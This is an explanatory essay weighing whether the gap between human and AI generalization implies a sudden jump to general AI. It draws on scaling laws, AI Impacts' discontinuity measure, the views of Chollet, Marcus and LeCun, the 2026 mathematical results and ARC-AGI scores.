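# Does a gap in how well AI generalizes imply a sudden jump to general AI?

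## The argument from a generalization gap to a sudden jump

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers feed the network examples, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. A chatbot such as ChatGPT first learns to predict the next word across trillions of words of text, a stage called pretraining. It then practises tasks and receives scores for its answers, which is called reinforcement learning.

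General AI would be a system that can learn any skill a person can, about as efficiently as a person. Some researchers think today's systems lack something that people have, that somebody will find it, and that AI ability will then jump. Others expect ability to increase continuously, possibly very fast. Much of the disagreement is about how well AI systems generalize.

### Generalization and sample efficiency

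Generalization means performing well on cases that differ from the training examples. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet separates three degrees of it. An image classifier trained on many labelled photographs of cats and dogs generalizes locally if it can sort new ones. A robot that can enter a random kitchen and make coffee generalizes broadly. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything encountered before, and in 2019 Chollet knew of no example outside biology. Theory gives little help with broad and extreme generalization. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues point out in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (2024) that the main mathematical theories assume that new data resemble the training data, and that no general guarantee exists when they do not.

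A system can do many things without being able to generalize. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that can play 57 Atari games but could not play a new 58th game.

The generalization gap here is the difference between how well people and AI systems perform on unfamiliar tasks. (Machine learning textbooks use the same phrase for the difference between a model's error on its training data and on test data.) The gap is qualitative if scaling up AI systems would not close it.

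Sample efficiency is how few examples a learner needs to reach a given skill. Dwarkesh Patel compares people and models on this measure in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*. A person hears and reads perhaps 200 million words before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel calls this a nearly million-fold difference, but at the low end of the range for models it is closer to fifty thousand-fold.

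A learner can be very sample-efficient and still generalize badly. For example, a program that assumes every relationship is a straight line needs only two data points to fit one, but its predictions go wrong when the real relationship curves. A system might also need a huge amount of training data and then handle unfamiliar situations well. Sample efficiency is easier to measure than generalization, because training words can simply be counted, while testing generalization requires tasks that are truly unfamiliar to the system. The best-documented difference between people and AI is therefore in sample efficiency, but the argument for a jump also requires a gap in generalization.

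### Scaling and inference compute

Scaling means improving a model by adding parameters, training data and training computation while keeping the method much the same. It rests on a finding that Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020, retold by the programming podcast CoRecursive, that test loss falls as a power law in each of these three quantities. Test loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by the same fraction, so returns diminish predictably. However, Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

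Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses while answering. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning, try several approaches and check its work without changing its parameters. *Why AI Progress Suddenly Feels Real*, The Transcript Desk's interview with the OpenAI researcher Yann Dubois, notes that GPT-5.5 Pro uses more computation per answer than GPT-5.5 Thinking, so it responds more slowly but is more likely to be right. Reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to use this computation well, appeared in September 2024. They can become much more capable without better pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but a capability score of 149 rather than 127.

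### The five steps

The case for a jump runs as follows.

1. People generalize to unfamiliar situations in a way that AI systems do not.
2. Scaling will not close that gap.
3. A new algorithmic idea will close it.
4. The idea works nearly as soon as somebody finds it.
5. General capability then rises suddenly.

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, discusses a similar argument in its survey *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. The argument is that if intelligence depends on something simple, researchers might find it in one step or a few, and because it is so valuable, each step would bring huge progress. AI Impacts finds this argument weak because people have invented many simple and valuable things, yet sudden leaps in technology have been rare.

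Every step in the list can be true while the next is false.

Start with the gap itself. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence (SSI), told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Somebody could agree and still regard this as a matter of degree that larger models will fix. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay has a mathematical reply. A standard scaling law gives the loss as

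L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the amount of data, and the rest are constants. The two terms simply add, so even infinitely many parameters would remove only the first. Suppose developers have already divided their computation between N and D in the best way. Removing the parameter term then lets the data term grow by a factor of 1 + β/α at the same loss. With the exponents that DeepMind's Chinchilla study estimated in 2022 (α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the model could make do with about 8.5 times less data, in line with Patel's figure of roughly ten. People do better by a factor of thousands at least. That is a strong argument against closing the sample-efficiency gap with parameters alone. It leaves open better data, more reinforcement learning and more inference compute, and it concerns prediction of familiar kinds of text. Accepting step 1 does not force anyone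 into step 2.

Even if scaling fails, one idea might not be enough to close the gap, which could consist of a dozen separate deficiencies. Sutskever mentions another possible obstacle, that human neurons may do more computation than people think, in which case closing the gap would depend partly on hardware. The gap could also remain but matter less than expected. Patel points out that companies can add common office tasks to the training data one after another, and that inefficient training is still worthwhile when its cost is spread over billions of sessions.

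The most interesting argument for step 4 is an analogy with ordinary programming in niplav's *On Discontinuous and Fast Takeoff* (2024). An implementation of an algorithm that is 99% finished fails to run, so it doesn't deliver even 1% of the benefit. That would explain why nobody sees much before the idea is complete, but it doesn't show that the first complete version will be strong, cheap or fast. niplav also grants that experience with neural networks suggests otherwise. The transformer, the 2017 network design behind most language models, fits step 4 poorly. Sutskever recalls that no experiment in the original paper used more than 64 graphics processors, and he agrees with Patel that the design became dominant only as people validated it with more and more computation.

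Even an idea that works at once might not produce step 5, because a better learner still has to learn. Sutskever compares the first such system to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and becomes a programmer or a doctor after a period of trial and error on the job. He accepts the gap, believes a principle is missing, and doubts that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, yet he still expects a gradual release. In the same interview, Patel counters that copies of one system could learn every job at the same time and pool what they learned, which people cannot do. How quickly step 5 follows step 4 depends a good deal on whether that pooling works.

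### Measuring a jump

"Sudden" needs a measure. AI Impacts counts a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate, and AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the calculation:

size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by dividing the jump by the previous yearly rate of progress, then subtracting the years since the previous record. If a test score has been rising 2 points a year and a new system suddenly raises it by 20, the discontinuity is ten years, or nine if a year has passed since the previous record. In AI Impacts' own example, a quantity that had grown by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 after a gap of five years, a discontinuity of 95 years. Subtracting the elapsed time excludes progress that only makes up for a delay, so a century of stagnation followed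 by a century's expected progress in one day scores zero. The group calls discontinuities of more than ten years substantial and those of more than a hundred large.

The first instance of something also doesn't count as a jump. The number of general AI systems will go from zero to one on some particular day, which equals infinitely many years of progress at the earlier rate but is uninformative. Step 5 therefore has to concern a measure with a history. A defender could reply that general AI might start at a high level on some new measure. AI Impacts answers that if the new measure mattered, an older and broader one, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, would jump as well. That seems right, and it means the claim can be tested against the older measure.

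The arrival of reasoning models illustrates the method. The best score on an index of many tests, published by the research group Epoch AI, rose 6 points a year for models without reasoning training and 14 points a year afterwards. The first reasoning model to top the index, o1-mini, scored 136.6 in September 2024, against 130.0 for the best model of the previous June. At 6 points a year, that is a discontinuity of about 0.9 years. Fitting the trend only to the record-setters before o1-mini gives a slower 3 points a year and a discontinuity of about two years. The result depends on the fitted trend, as it often does with this method, but both figures are far below ten years, and the change in slope was larger than the jump.

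Progress can be very fast without being discontinuous. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the evaluation group METR, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. A year at the new pace puts a model some six years ahead of the old trend without a leap on any single day. AI Impacts would treat such a stretch as a new, faster trend once two surprising points in a row had confirmed it. Part of the acceleration may be catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research together. niplav cites a model by Tom Davidson whose median forecast has AI going from automating 20% of tasks to 100% in about three years, which would be very fast but not especially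 discontinuous.

Whether AI appears to jump also depends on what is measured. A test score can rise suddenly while the underlying ability improves gradually, for instance when the test gives no credit for nearly correct answers. Two measures of ability can also disagree. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets OpenAI's data as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the models improved through later training and reasoning.

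Effects on the world also have thresholds. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes two models from late 2025 as incrementally better in a way that crossed an invisible line and made many harder coding problems solvable. AI Impacts compares this to boats that improve steadily until one can reach the next island. It adds that people who see a valuable threshold coming spend heavily to reach it, and the cost offsets much of the sudden gain. This argument is weaker for a threshold nobody foresaw. Effects can also lag behind measured progress, and in 2025 Sutskever was puzzled that economic impact trailed so far behind test results. Step 5 is a claim about ability, so a jump in one score, or in what customers do, is only indirect evidence for it.

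### The smooth view

On the opposing view, generalization improves by degrees with more data, larger models, and more computation in training and use. New ideas matter, but there are many of them, most help modestly, and they tend to work poorly at first. The best system at any time is therefore only slightly better than the one before it. One reason to expect this, given by Pachocki (2026) in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, is that the varied methods of modern AI mostly harness one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, also thinks a burst of better training algorithms could come as early as 2027, so the view does not imply slow progress.

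*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) provides some support. Patel and Han trained small models using combinations of published model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more compute-efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. But the experiments were small, so they would miss an idea that helps only in large models. The average gain from past ideas also can't rule out an exceptional one.

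If the jump view is right, existing methods should stall on unfamiliar tasks no matter how much computation developers use in training or in answering. The first system to overcome this limit should then be ten or more years ahead on a broad measure, with no half-as-good version before it. It might well come from a laboratory that doesn't have the most computers. SSI had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview, far less than its largest rivals, and Sutskever considered that enough to show that a different approach works.

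If the smooth view is right, scores on unfamiliar tasks should climb with the methods developers already have. A new method should first appear in a weak form and improve over several versions. At most, it should change the rate of progress or put its owner a year or two ahead. Competitors should stay close. Patel cites an Epoch estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. Governments and developers would also have more warning and so more chance to prepare, which the AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, describes as the practical advantage of a continuous path.

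Results on unfamiliar tasks can help settle the dispute, and so can the record of how much each new algorithm improved performance when it first worked. Steady progress on familiar tasks cannot settle it, because both sides expect such progress until someone finds the missing idea.

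## What Chollet, Marcus and LeCun say scaling lacks

François Chollet, Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun are prominent critics of the idea that scaling alone leads to general AI. Chollet thinks current systems need far too much experience to learn each skill. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks neural networks fail on inputs unlike their training examples because they don't work with variables as algebra does. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks a system can't learn how the physical world behaves from text alone.

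All three accept the first three steps of the argument for a jump: people generalize better than AI systems, scaling will not close the gap, and new ideas will. Chollet and LeCun reject the last two steps and expect gradual progress. Marcus has argued about what is missing but has not forecast a sudden arrival of general AI.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argues that developers can "buy" as much skill as they want at a given task, either by building in knowledge or by supplying more training data. High skill is therefore poor evidence of intelligence, which he defines as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In slightly simplified notation, a system's intelligence over a range of tasks is

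I = average over tasks of [ w · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

- θ is the level of skill that counts as having learned the task, and w is how much the tester values the task.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The sum runs over all such courses.
- GD, the generalization difficulty, is the part of the solution that the training cases do not supply. It is 0 when the simplest perfect solution to the training cases also handles the test, and close to 1 when that solution is no help.
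- P stands for priors, the part of the solution that the system contained before training.
- E stands for experience, the information in training that was both relevant to the task and new to the system.

Chollet measures GD, P and E in lengths of computer code, relative to the shortest program that solves the task. If access to the untrained system would shorten that program by a fifth, P is 0.2.

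Suppose two systems learn the same task equally well and would get the same mark on an ordinary exam. Ignoring the weights, both have GD = 0.6 and P = 0.2. One absorbs everything useful the first time, so E = 0.8 and its score is 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.6. The other has to see the same useful information several times before absorbing it. Information it failed to absorb is still new to it the next time, so E rises to 2.8 and its score falls to 0.6 / (0.2 + 2.8) = 0.2.

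This is a serious objection to reading exam results as progress towards general AI. More training data can raise a model's skill while E rises just as fast, and if the new data resemble the test, GD falls as well. But the formula doesn't imply a gap that scale cannot close. The score is a ratio that can rise by small amounts, and a larger model that learns the same task from less data scores higher. The basic formula also leaves out computation, so a model that reasons for a week before answering scores as well as one that answers immediately.

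Nobody can calculate I for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet's practical substitute was ARC, a collection of puzzles that require little knowledge and give only a few examples each.

Other researchers have questioned how much Chollet's definition covers. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that efficient learning is all that people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how fast a system learns new tasks, which is close to Chollet's measure. They object to his use of people as the yardstick because people are bad at many useful things. LeCun is a co-author, so he and Chollet largely agree on what to measure.

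Chollet also distinguishes tests that are new only to the system from those that are new to its developers as well. A system may handle a situation it has never met because its developers foresaw it and prepared the system. He gives more credit when neither the system nor its developers had met anything like it. This is a demanding standard, and AI's mathematical results of 2026 are an interesting case to judge by it.

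### Marcus and the identity function

Marcus's best-known evidence is a 1997 experiment, which he describes in *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018). He trained small networks on the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns whatever number it is given. The networks received numbers in binary, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit. He trained them only on even numbers, such as 2, 4, 8 and 12, and then tested them on both odd and even numbers.

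| Number | Input in binary | In the training set? | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 01100 | yes | 12 |
| 6 | 00110 | no | 6 |
| 15 | 01111 | no | 14 |

The failure on 15 follows from how such networks learn. The training procedure changes a connection in proportion to the activity of the unit where it starts. Every even number ends in 0, so the last input unit is always off during training, and the connections leading from it never change. The network also learns to keep the last output unit off. Given 01111, it copies the first four digits and leaves the last one at 0, producing 01110, which is 14. Marcus found the same thing every time, and extra units or layers did not help.

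Marcus concluded that networks can interpolate within the "training space", the cloud of points around their training examples, but cannot extrapolate beyond it. He thinks people can extrapolate because they use variables. A person who has grasped "return x" can replace x with anything, including a number unlike any they saw before. Marcus adds that seven-month-old infants can learn an abstract rule from a few examples in two minutes and apply it to new sounds.

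The experiment is less conclusive than it looks, because "copy every digit" and "copy the first four digits, then write 0" give the same answer for every even number, so the training data do not favour either rule. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) makes a related objection, that people find the task easy because the identity function stands out to them. The network has no information about which output unit belongs with which input unit. Many real tasks have no such pairing. For example, a network that reads handwritten digits takes in pixels and outputs categories, so it cannot simply copy its input.

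*Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) reports that several networks with different designs avoid this problem. They learn the identity function from even numbers and also get odd numbers right. One uses convolution, which applies the same connection strengths at every digit, so what it learns about the fours column also applies to the ones column, and it works on numbers of any length. Another converts the digits into a single number and fits a straight line. In Chollet's terms, these designs have better priors. A person who finds Marcus's task obvious also relies on a prior, that all digits should be treated the same way.

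Marcus accepts that convolution solves one class of such problems, but he claims that deep learning, the use of networks with many layers, offers no general solution. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he says the identity task is only an illustration and that anyone could devise a fix for it. The main question is whether designers must supply the right assumption for each kind of problem, or whether a network can learn a wide range of such assumptions from varied data.

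The line between interpolation and extrapolation is hard to draw. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) recounts a challenge to the distinction from a 2021 paper that LeCun co-wrote. That paper counts a prediction as interpolation only if the new case lies inside the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training points. In data with hundreds of dimensions, such as images, a new case almost never does, so successful networks extrapolate all the time. Marcus's own experiment illustrates this. Binary numbers are the corners of a cube in several dimensions, and no corner is an average of other corners. The number 6 therefore lies outside the hull of 2, 4, 8 and 12, yet the network handles it. The network fails on 15, which differs from the training examples in a digit that never varied. This is a real weakness, but it is much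 more specific than an inability to extrapolate.

Today's chatbots can handle some of Marcus's other examples. In 2018 he defined a "schmister" as a sister between 10 and 21 years old, and wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from such a definition. Chatbots now use a new word correctly after one sentence of explanation. They also answer his question about whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or the pin. As far as he knew at the time, nobody had tried such questions with deep learning. Transformers help here because, like convolution, they apply the same parameters at every position in a text.

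His evidence of brittleness concerns older systems too. One Atari-playing program failed at Breakout when researchers moved the paddle up or down. When researchers inserted a distracting sentence into passages of text, the average accuracy of 16 question-answering models fell from 75% to 36%. These results show that a system can score well with a shallow solution, but not that larger models trained on more varied data will have the same faults.

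Marcus wants to combine neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, rather than abandon neural networks. Models that write and run computer code while answering a question already do something like this, so progress of this kind could support both Marcus's position and the view that progress toward general AI will be smooth.

### LeCun's comparison of a child with a language model

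LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after 12 years, to build an alternative to language models. His company, AMI, reportedly raised $1 billion in its first funding round (Dina 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He often supports his case with a calculation, which he repeated at a computer vision conference in September 2026. The numbers appear in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, an edited Chinese text of the talk.

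The public text on the internet comes to about 20 trillion words, or 30 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), at two to three bytes each. A child receives visual information through about two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying roughly one byte a second. By the age of four the totals are

text: 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 90 terabytes

vision: 2 megabytes per second × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour ≈ 115 terabytes

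Both totals are close to LeCun's round figure of 100 terabytes, or 100 trillion bytes. 雷峰网 gives the child's waking hours as 60,000, but four years contain only about 35,000 hours in all. His total fits 16,000 waking hours, or about eleven a day. LeCun adds that a person would need some 400,000 years to read the text, which is correct for someone reading eight hours a day. He concludes that a four-year-old has taken in as much data as the largest text collections contain, and that text alone therefore cannot produce human-level intelligence.

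The arithmetic is correct, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion. Some models now train on more than 100 trillion words, which would be far more data than the child receives. Bytes are also a poor measure of what a learner can use. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives about 7 gigabytes and learns almost nothing, because each moment repeats the one before. Chollet's E would include only the part that is new and relevant, probably a small fraction of the 115 terabytes. Text is much denser, since one sentence can report the result of years of experiments.

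A defender of LeCun could answer that learning by prediction requires redundancy, because a video has no regularities to learn if no part of it can be guessed from the rest. That explains how a child could learn physics from repetitive scenes, but it doesn't justify comparing total bytes, which counts redundant and informative bytes equally. Another difficulty is that people who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still grow up with ordinary intelligence, though touch and hearing also teach them about the physical world.

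The calculation is also hard to reconcile with the claim that people learn from much less data. Patel counted words and found people tens of thousands of times more efficient, but the child and the model take in roughly the same amount of data when it is measured in bytes. If bytes were the right measure, the obvious remedy would be to train existing models on video, which would be more scaling rather than a new idea. LeCun's argument for a new idea therefore depends on a separate claim that predicting video in the usual way does not work.

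LeCun's examples from behaviour are stronger than the byte count. A ten-year-old can clear a table and load a dishwasher when first asked. A 17-year-old learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice and rarely crashes. Developers have billions of hours of driving recordings, yet LeCun said in September 2026 that nobody had built a car that drives itself everywhere under all conditions. The teenager already has 17 years of experience of moving objects before the first lesson, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the learning algorithm. It does suggest that people learn something from that experience that machines have not learned from driving recordings.

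### Prediction in an abstract space

LeCun thinks people acquire a world model, an internal representation that lets a system predict what its actions will lead to. Columbia Engineering quotes him as saying that predicting the outcome of a series of actions is what makes reasoning and planning possible. A system with such a model could predict where several plans would lead and carry out the one that ends closest to its goal, without training on that particular task.

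Next-word prediction works for text partly because a model can assign a probability to every possible next word. A video has too many possible next frames for a model to do the same. LeCun gives the example of a camera pointed at the corner of a room. The next frame depends on whether somebody walks in, which the current frame doesn't show. A system that must predict every pixel wastes computation on details that nobody could predict.

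His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It works in four steps.

1. A network called an encoder turns what the system sees now into a list of numbers, its representation.
2. An encoder does the same for what comes next, or for a part of the image that the first encoder could not see.
3. A second network, the predictor, estimates the later representation from the earlier one. In a world model it also receives the action the system is about to take.
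4. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the difference between the estimate and the actual representation.

Because the comparison is between representations, the encoder can leave out the movement of leaves and keep the position of an approaching car. But it could also discard all information about the scene by giving every scene the same representation. The predictions would then be perfectly accurate but useless, a failure known as collapse. JEPA systems therefore need an extra mechanism to keep the representations of different scenes distinct.

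Results so far are promising but limited. In early 2024 LeCun called V-JEPA, Meta's first version for video, a first step. V-JEPA 2, its 2025 successor, was trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. With it, robot arms could pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in the training data. On October 29, 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero released a study comparing a small model with a language model 660 times larger. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, reports that they found the small model represented the world better.

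That is evidence that size isn't all that matters, but it is weaker evidence that the approach leads to general AI, because a good representation is only one part of a system that can learn a job. The approach has not yet produced a capable household robot or a car that can drive itself anywhere, which are LeCun's own yardsticks.

LeCun's approach also has competitors. 雷峰网 describes four groups that all claim to build world models. One generates realistic video and expects physical laws to emerge from predicting frames well enough, which is the scaling view applied to images. Another builds three-dimensional scenes directly, a third simulates physics explicitly, and the fourth follows LeCun. In September, LeCun advised his audience to stop working on language models and generative models. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, are more cautious. They find the argument for JEPA and similar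 designs persuasive but reject the idea that any single architecture will win. They expect fast learning to require several kinds of model working together, which makes a single decisive algorithm less likely.

### The mathematical results of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Language models should not be able to settle problems that defeated mathematicians for decades if they can only recombine what they have read. The Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers calls the results extraordinarily impressive in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), and he had not necessarily expected to see one of the problems solved in his lifetime. That problem concerns how many points one needs before every colouring of the lines between them, with k colours, must contain a triangle of a single colour. The model proved that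 this number grows faster than exponentially in k. Another result was the first example of a non-sofic group, whose existence had been one of the most important open questions in group theory.

Gowers noticed that almost all of the most famous problems the models had solved by then were solved with counterexamples, including the Jacobian conjecture in algebra and the unit distance conjecture about points in a plane. He was cautious about concluding that the models mostly search through many candidates until one works, because they had also found proofs of difficult statements and because "finding a counterexample" is hard to define. For example, Vinogradov's theorem is that every odd number above some threshold is a sum of three primes. Its proof refutes the claim that no such threshold exists, yet no mathematician would call it a counterexample. Gowers also expected his description to go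 out of date quickly.

The results count most against Marcus's early account. A construction that refutes a long-standing conjecture was not in the training data, and mathematicians had not found it through their usual examples. If producing it still counts as interpolation between known techniques, then interpolation is enough for important research and is not much of a limit. Marcus can fairly reply that these systems are very different from the three-layer networks he tested, since they reason at length and can use symbols in their writing.

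Chollet's definition holds up better. An open problem is new to both the system and its developers, so the results meet his stricter standard for novelty. But his formula for intelligence divides by experience, and these models have read far more mathematics than any person. They may be highly skilled and very capable of handling novelty, yet still learn inefficiently. Inefficient learning no longer seems to imply that a system can't do anything really new.

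LeCun has a more specific problem. Goldfeder and colleagues repeat his argument that the errors of language models multiply. If a model makes a fatal error with probability e at each token, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

Under the formula, a model that makes one error per thousand tokens would get a 10,000-token answer right about once in 22,000 attempts, so long proofs should be nearly impossible. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never repairs one. A model that checks its reasoning and corrects its mistakes violates both assumptions. The mathematical results are strong evidence that such repair works, at least where checking is reliable.

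LeCun replies that mathematics and code are unusually favourable cases. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said in Seoul in October 2026 that language models excel at them because both consist of predictable sequences, while most information about the real world is much harder to predict. He had told the September conference that text would not be sufficient for human-level intelligence, however well models scored in mathematics or programming.

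"Predictable" is an odd word for a proof that specialists had failed to find. His point would be stronger if he said that mathematics and code are easy to check. A computer can run a program or verify a formal proof in seconds, so a model can get reliable scores on millions of practice attempts. A robot learning to load dishwashers gets slower and messier feedback, and its mistakes can break plates. On this reading the reply is reasonable, but it narrows LeCun's claim to a gap in physical skills and other work where feedback is slow or unclear. The reply also implies that existing methods have closed part of the gap in at least one demanding field, as the smooth view predicts.

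### Whether they expect a sudden arrival

Chollet's clearest statements concern an intelligence explosion, the idea that an AI could design a better AI, which would design a still better one, and so on at increasing speed. On his website, Chollet dates his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* to November 27, 2017 and attributes the idea to a profound misunderstanding of intelligence. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes the essay's summary, in which Chollet argues that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, other people and a culture. In his view, the environment rather than the brain currently limits what people can do, and much of human intelligence is stored in civilization, so a better brain on its own would change less than one might think.

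Chollet's second argument, in AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, is that when one part of a self-improving system gets better, another part starts to hold it back. If a research project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thinking would only double its speed. Chollet's main example is science. In *The Singularity is not coming*, he argues that scientific progress has been linear even though the number of researchers has grown exponentially and each generation builds on earlier results. He expects a self-improving AI to stagnate "soon enough, rather than explode".

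The science example depends on a measure of progress that nobody can calculate precisely. The sharp acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 also fits poorly with a general rule of linear progress. The jump in steps 4 and 5 differs slightly from an explosion, because one new algorithm could put its owner ten years ahead without any self-improvement. The bottleneck argument still applies to that case, because a better learner would have to wait for experiments, data and other people. Chollet's account of AI's history in *On the Measure of Intelligence* also weighs against a jump. He describes slow progress from programs with no generalization, through machine learning systems that generalize locally, towards more flexible ones. He rejects the explosion outright, and his reasons count against step 5 more than against step 4.

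Marcus's papers give indirect evidence about whether he expects a sudden jump. *Deep Learning* describes the technique as one tool among many and discusses what should supplement it, and the full title of *The Next Decade in AI* refers to four steps towards robust AI. A programme with several parts suggests several advances, but the last part could still produce a jump by making all the others work together, so he cannot be counted on either side.

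LeCun expects no sudden jump to general AI. "It's not going to be an event. It's going to be gradual progress," he said in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024. He attributed to science fiction the idea that somebody will discover the secret of general AI and switch on a machine. He said systems must learn how the world works from video, remember, reason, and plan at several levels of detail. Each ability needs new techniques, and combining them is a further problem. He expected this to take at least a decade and probably much longer, partly because researchers would meet obstacles they could not yet see. He also called scale "necessary but not sufficient", so even the right design would have to wait for better hardware.

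When he told Fortune (2026) in January 2026 that world models would be "the next AI revolution", he meant a change in the methods researchers use, though the phrase can suggest otherwise. That April, he told Brown University (2026) in an interview that within five years people might at best be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it.

His view of generality is also hard to square with general AI arriving at a single moment. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people are specialists who handle a tiny fraction of all possible problems, so there is no general intelligence for a machine to reach. They report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, disagrees, holding that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. They reply that real brains never have enough of any of these. A system that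 could learn any human skill would be enormously important whether or not it counted as general, and it could still arrive suddenly, so the dispute matters less to the question of a jump than it may seem.

LeCun's better argument is that weaker versions will come first. He told Fridman that developers will build systems with all the characteristics of human-level intelligence, but only at the level of a cat or a parrot, and then work upwards. He expects many groups to do this at the same time, so he doesn't think one of them will get far ahead. His argument directly contradicts step 4 and predicts that robots with the common sense of a cat will appear well before any system that can learn a person's job as quickly as a person can.

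## ARC-AGI-1 and 2: a flat line, then reasoning models

Results on Chollet's 2019 puzzle test, now called ARC-AGI-1, are the best evidence for the jump view. Language models grew enormously between 2020 and early 2024 but still solved almost none of the puzzles. Reasoning models then solved most of them within months.

### An ARC puzzle

Each puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and one new input grid. In every pair, the same rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and use it to produce the whole output for the new grid, and gets two attempts. Models receive the grids as digits, one for each of ten colours. In this invented example, which is much easier than most real puzzles, 0 is the background.

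```
Pair A           Pair B           New grid
000    000       000    000       0300
200 -> 222       000 -> 000       0000 -> ?
000    000       040    044       6000
```

Taken alone, pair A fits the rule "fill the row". In pair B, the cell to the left of the 4 stays empty, so the rule must be to extend each coloured cell to the right edge. The correct output is 0333, 0000, 6666. The new grid is wider than the others and has two coloured cells, so a solver who only copied the earlier outputs would fail.

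Chollet wanted a test that nobody could prepare for, so that developers could not get a high score by adding training data. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that people therefore wrote every puzzle by hand and gave each a different rule. The puzzles require no language or facts, only ideas that children have by about the age of four, such as objects and counting. Official scores come from puzzles that the organisers keep secret. Two people who tried ARC-AGI-1's secret puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

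### From 5% to 75.7%

GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test. Chollet called this a "step-function increase in AI capabilities".

By AI Impacts' method, this rise was a substantial discontinuity. Language models had gained 1.25 points a year, so a rise of about 71 points equals about 57 years of progress at that rate, or 56 after subtracting the seven months since GPT-4o. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had already scored well above GPT-4o that autumn, so the rise came in two steps, though only about three months apart.

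The flat line describes language models only. According to Chollet, programs that simply tried large numbers of candidate rules had reached up to 50% years earlier. Reaching 50% within five years of the test's publication means an average gain of at least ten points a year, and o3 was at most about two and a half years ahead of that trend. By the time of o3's result, a combination of programs from ARC Prize's yearly competition, all cheap to run, could score 81% on another hidden set. o3's result was still more important, because it could also write code and answer questions, while those programs could only solve ARC puzzles. But measured against all software rather than language models alone, the jump was far smaller than 56 years.

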